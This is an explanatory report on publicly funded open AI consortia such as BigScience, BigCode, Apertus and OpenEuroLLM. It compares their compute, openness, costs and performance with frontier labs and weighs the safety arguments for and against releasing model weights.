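Spending at the frontier has grown faster than Cottier expected. In one online discussion, Cottier thought it plausible that even the biggest companies would be unwilling to spend $100 million on compute for a single training run by 2030. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 reportedly cost up to that much in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, which equals the value of BigScience's computing grant about every half hour.

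The research group Epoch AI estimates the training compute of AI models and combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. The table compares some of its figures with BLOOM's compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

| Model (developer, release) | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of BLOOM | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek, December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 146.5 |
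| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 170 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1,300 | 147.4 |

Kimi K2.5 would have taken almost five years to train on the 384 GPUs used for BLOOM, running at the same speed, and GPT-5 would have taken about 55. A consortium with BigScience's resources would therefore fall far short of the frontier labs.

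But compute does not fully determine the scores in the table. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about an eleventh of the compute, and scored slightly higher than Grok 4. Developers who follow the leaders can evidently save a great deal of compute. By April 2026, though, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

Open-weight models as a group are now months behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025, and at four months for the period from January to May 2026. Some other measures give longer lags:

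- For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones.

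The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to public questions or accidentally train on them. Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the lag in 2022. In November of that year, two and a half years after GPT-3 was published, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

Cottier's forecast about sponsored developers has still held up, because companies closed most of this gap. The leading open-weight models come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Cloutier and colleagues single out Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as able to do many of the coding and agent tasks from which Anthropic made its fortune.

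Z.ai began in a position fairly similar to BigScience's. In August 2022, a month after BLOOM's release, Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model. Z.ai, then a start-up called Zhipu.AI, had sponsored the training compute, and the project's leader also belonged to a laboratory sponsored by the Chinese government. Cottier judged GLM-130B probably better than GPT-3. BigScience had planned to last a year, but Z.ai kept building models, and Epoch AI ranked its GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

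A publicly funded consortium may now be able to afford the compute for a model like Kimi K2.5. Fifteen times the compute of BLOOM's final run would have cost about $48 million at 2022 cloud prices. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, which would bring the cost down to about $12 million in 2026. By Cottier's rule, a project needs about three times the compute of its final run, so the total would be around $36 million, before salaries and data. This is a rough estimate, and newer open models may have needed much more. A state could afford that amount, but it would also need to find experienced engineers and pay them enough to stay.

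## What is the case for open consortia, and what have later ones achieved?

The main benefit of an open consortium is that outsiders can see how it made its model, including the training data, which companies rarely publish. The main objection is that nobody can recall a model after its release. Three later projects, BigCode, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, have solved many of BigScience's practical problems, but none has caught up with the leading companies.

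### What the public gains

Many companies now publish their models' weights, so a consortium has to offer something more. In *Apertus*, the technical report on a Swiss model, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain that most open-weight models come without their training data, and often with little information about it beyond the number of tokens. BigCode, a collaboration that builds models for writing code, makes a similar case in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). Anyone auditing its model can also examine the training data.

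Auditing a consortium's model generally reveals little about the stronger, closed models that most people use, but researchers can answer some questions only if they know exactly what a model was trained on. The Apertus team, for example, tested whether their model could recite texts that appeared up to 128 times in training, which required knowing how often each one appeared. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Prelude 9B* that open data also matters to companies that must check the origin and legal status of a model's data.

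Consortia also serve languages that companies neglect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues argue that most models focus on one language or a few with plenty of text. About 40% of Apertus's training data, by contrast, is in languages other than English. Companies have improved at this, and the researchers name Alibaba's Qwen3 as an exception.

A public body can also adapt a company's model instead of training its own. According to Slator, the European Commission's translation department released a model for all 24 official EU languages in July 2026. It builds on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. This approach is probably cheaper, but it works only while companies keep releasing suitable models, and any details the company withheld about its training data remain undisclosed.

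Another argument for open consortia is that they give more people a say in the design. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) argues that code models learn from the open-source community's work, and that open governance can help ensure a wider community benefits from them. But open participation isn't the same as public consent. BigScience's participants were self-selected, and most people whose writing ends up in a training set will never join a working group. BigCode partly addresses this by letting programmers look up their code in the dataset and withdraw it without joining the project, though they first have to find out that the dataset exists.

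Supporters of public funding say it should buy something everyone can use. The EU's Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform promises on its web page about the OpenEuroLLM project that open data, models and training resources will help smaller businesses. Charles University in Prague, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, expects the models to make European companies more competitive.

The public may pay for a model that is worse than one a company gives away. OpenEuroLLM (2025) argues that countries and companies can adapt an open model to their own needs and stay in control of it, but they can do most of that with a company's open-weight model. The case for public funding is stronger for data and tools. OpenEuroLLM has put a shared catalogue of training data on several European supercomputers, which saves other projects from collecting and storing the same text again.

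Consortia also spread expertise, and Cottier found that a lack of expertise was the second-largest barrier to building a GPT-3-like model. Some supporters see spreading it as protection against concentrated power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, warns against rules that restrict open models. It argues that only groups able to afford to train their own models, or willing to steal them, would then have the most powerful technology, and that they could become more powerful than any state. A speaker from FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, made a milder version of the point in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, saying that having many developers avoids concentrating power and that capable open-weight models greatly benefit independent researchers.

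This argument depends on how good the open models are, because a consortium that is years behind does little to limit a leading company's power. One that caught up would limit it more, but its releases would also be more dangerous.

### The safety objection

A company that runs its own model can add safeguards, cut off an abusive user or withdraw the model, but a consortium that publishes weights has no such control over copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove any safeguards, and a licence like BLOOM's won't deter someone who intends serious harm.

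Some models are released without safeguards. In *Prelude 9B*, the announcement of its first model, the OpenEuroLLM consortium warns that the model has no safety filtering and never refuses a request. The consortium leaves the necessary precautions to whoever builds a chatbot on the model. A model of that size is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but releasing a frontier model this way would be hard to defend.

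Cottier's broader worry in the Rethink Priorities study was that sharing knowledge would leave less time for safety research before someone builds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Even the leading developer in that race doesn't discover everything it needs, so it reaches transformative AI sooner if others share what they know.

Diffusion also lets other developers follow closely behind the leader at lower cost, and sometimes overtake it. Developers in a close race are less willing to accept the delays and expense of making their systems safe. As more developers join, one of them is more likely to act recklessly, and all of them will find it harder to agree on restraint.

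Cottier also grants that diffusion has benefits:

- More outsiders can scrutinise the leading developers and press them to be careful.
- More researchers can work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.
- More people can use AI to defend themselves against harmful uses of it.

Cottier's best guess was that diffusion is still harmful on balance, because more people work on making AI more capable than on scrutiny or alignment. Cottier also suspected that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Both views were tentative, and Cottier left a thorough comparison of benefits and harms to later work. Cottier did support some research outside the leading labs, mainly on alignment.

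### Cottier's proposals for limiting diffusion

Cottier thought computing power was the best thing to restrict, but other researchers had already covered it, so the study's proposals mostly concern data and ideas:

- Developers should avoid releasing large new datasets. They could offer "structured access" instead, which would let others train models on the data without receiving a copy.
- The leading labs should discuss privately which algorithmic discoveries to keep to themselves. Cottier guessed that such talks had a 20% chance, with a 90% interval of 1% to 50%, of leading them to publish one fewer discovery a year as important as the Chinchilla scaling laws.
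- The labs should spend more on protecting their research from theft.
- Developers of the most advanced models should offer structured access to them where there is a strong enough case for beneficial uses.

Cottier considered the proposals on data and ideas probably worthwhile, but wanted more research before anyone acted on them.

The proposal on datasets conflicts with the purpose of an open consortium. Cottier ranked what developers publish by its potential for harm, with algorithmic discoveries first, then training data, models, software tools and training code. The Apertus team published something in each of the five categories.

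Cottier's case studies suggest that such releases do little to speed up the leaders. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power for GPT-3-like models, but had not known how useful those models would be. Open publication mostly helped developers further behind. Cottier estimated that the lack of open-source training code had delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by two months, but Meta's OPT-175B by only two weeks.

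BLOOM therefore probably had almost no effect on when anyone will build transformative AI. It may have slightly increased the number of people able to train large models, but that number was growing anyway as training got cheaper. The safety objection is much stronger against a consortium that could match the frontier labs, because its releases would give everyone abilities that only a few companies had before.

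### BigCode

The table compares BLOOM with the main models from the three later projects. The compute figures for the later models use the same formula as before, C = 6ND.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2 |
| StarCoderBase | May 2023 | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10²² | 65 |
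| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 214 |
| Prelude 9B | December 2026 | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,100 |

BigCode is the direct successor to BigScience. Hugging Face ran it with the research arm of ServiceNow, an American software company. They invited researchers from around the world and again divided the work among working groups. The two companies committed engineers, researchers and legal staff, and trained the models on their own computing clusters. BigCode therefore relied less on volunteers than BigScience had and didn't need a grant of time on a public supercomputer, but it depended more on companies.

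BigCode also had a narrower goal. It trained StarCoderBase on code, then trained it further on 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. Both are less than a tenth of BLOOM's size. According to *StarCoder* (2023), StarCoderBase outperformed every open code model that handled several programming languages, and matched or beat code-cushman-001, an early OpenAI code model. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was far better at programming, so BigCode had caught up with an older generation of OpenAI's models, as BigScience had tried to do with GPT-3.

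StarCoder's training data came from The Stack, a collection of GitHub code under permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse. This was a clear improvement on the GPL-only GitHub code in ROOTS. BigCode kept a responsible-use licence but revised it to suit businesses better and added a guide to help users follow it. The licence still restricts use, so the objection that such a model isn't truly open source also applies to StarCoder.

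*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* also says that BigCode always chose the more responsible option, even where it might limit adoption or later research. BigScience had similar aims, but BigCode had staff whose job was to pursue them.

### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list three leaders and a core team of 17, all from the two universities, along with dozens of contributors and advisers, most of whom also worked at Swiss institutions. The project could therefore rely on people whom institutions already employed, and avoided BigScience's dilemma over whether to found a legal entity. But it gave the wider public a much smaller role than BigScience did.

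Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team used up to 4,096 GPUs, more than ten times as many as BigScience used for BLOOM. Training the larger version took about 16 times as much compute as BLOOM. This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a public consortium has already trained a model on a similar scale to a leading Chinese company.

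Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model, meaning one whose developers publish the data recipe and code as well as the weights. They report that it rivals or beats companies' open-weight models of similar size on multilingual tests. This is a good result, but a modest one for so much compute. DeepSeek-V3.2, released three months later, scored close to GPT-5 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about a third less compute than Apertus.

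Compute therefore no longer seems to be the main obstacle for a consortium with a national supercomputer. The companies' advantage probably comes from how they use it. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas Apertus uses all of them. This lets the companies build much larger models with the same compute. They also put great effort into further training on difficult tasks. If this explanation is right, expertise now matters more than compute, the reverse of Cottier's ranking in 2022.

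The Apertus team avoided BigScience's mistake of training a model too large for its data. Apertus 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 or so that the Chinchilla rule recommends. That rule minimises only the compute used in training. Training a smaller model for longer uses more compute at first, but everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less.

Apertus also addressed many of BigScience's problems with data rights. The team used only openly available data and left out pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit. They applied the opt-outs from January 2025 to older copies of the web, so site owners who opted out after their pages had been copied still had some protection.

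The team used the Goldfish objective to keep the model from reproducing its training text word for word. Ordinary training corrects the model's prediction of every token, but this method skips some tokens, so the model never learns to reproduce a whole passage exactly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that it suppressed verbatim recall without harming performance on other tasks.

They released the weights, checkpoints, training code and scripts for rebuilding the data under permissive licences. Anyone with enough computing power could in principle repeat the training, which wasn't possible with BLOOM.

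Apertus's training data covers 1,811 languages, but BLOOM's failure with Yoruba shows that a model can be trained on a language and still handle it badly. The 149 languages in the instruction data better indicate where the team tried to make the model useful. They include Romansh, a small Swiss language that a company would have little reason to support.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM is the most formal of the three projects. It has 20 partners. Jan Hajič of Charles University coordinates the project, and the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* lists about a dozen universities, four supercomputing centres and several companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn.

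The partners work under a grant agreement with the EU, which gives them a budget for the work itself. BigScience never had one. The EU pays part of the costs, at rates of 25% or 50%. Hajič (2025), in *OpenEuroLLM*, puts the total for a group of related projects at about €80 million plus computing time. OpenEuroLLM receives only part of that.

Money and contracts did not secure enough compute for OpenEuroLLM. In December 2025 the consortium obtained time on LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5, four of Europe's largest public supercomputers. Three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still described finding enough compute for the final models as a significant challenge. Using several machines makes a project less dependent on any one of them, but engineers have to make their software work on each.

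OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B in early December 2026, almost two years after the project began. In March it had been aiming for an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer". If that meant the summer of 2026, the release was several months late. Training Prelude took about 1.4 times as much compute as training BLOOM and used 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. OpenEuroLLM is also training a 32-billion-parameter model.

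The consortium reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models it tested on multilingual benchmarks. In English, it is broadly competitive with other fully open models of similar size. Prelude only continues text, and a version that follows instructions is due within weeks, so it is too early to compare it with company chatbots. Its design closely follows Alibaba's Qwen 3, so consortia evidently benefit from the spread of AI techniques as well as contributing to it.

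Prelude is more open than BLOOM. Its weights, checkpoints, code and training records are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. The consortium has also published the data for the main part of training and is still preparing the data for the final phase.

English, mathematics and code make up 80% of OpenEuroLLM's training data, which is surprising for a project about European languages. Some 35 other languages share the remaining 20%, but that is still about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, more than five times as much text as BLOOM was trained on in all its languages together. For languages with too little text, OpenEuroLLM worked with a separate project, EuroLLM, to create a synthetic dataset. EuroLLM has its own model with 22 billion parameters, which *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes as covering the 24 official EU languages and 11 others.

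### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

BigScience resembled an experiment at CERN, whereas people who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want something closer to the laboratory itself. In March 2023 LAION, a German non-profit known for its open datasets, petitioned governments to build an international, publicly funded facility with about 100,000 AI chips, about 260 times as many as BigScience used to train BLOOM. Expert staff would run it under the oversight of elected institutions in the participating countries.

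LAION wanted the facility to produce open-source models. The facility would have had the permanent staff, public mandate and computing power that BigScience lacked. The safety objection would also have fully applied to it, since a machine of that size could have trained frontier models. LAION argued that openness would itself improve safety, because many more researchers could study the models. That is a good argument for giving researchers access, but they could have access without the weights being released to everyone.

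The European Commission has chosen a more modest approach with RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. RAISE is a virtual institute that pools computing power, data and funding for scientists in different countries. Unlike BigScience, it has public money for research as well as computing, but it has no treaty of its own or central laboratory like CERN's. Its main purpose is to support AI in science, not to build and release a single general-purpose model.

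CERN itself signed a statement of intent with Mistral in October 2026 to develop a model trained on simulated particle collisions. They announced no budget or timeline (Constantin, *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, 2026).
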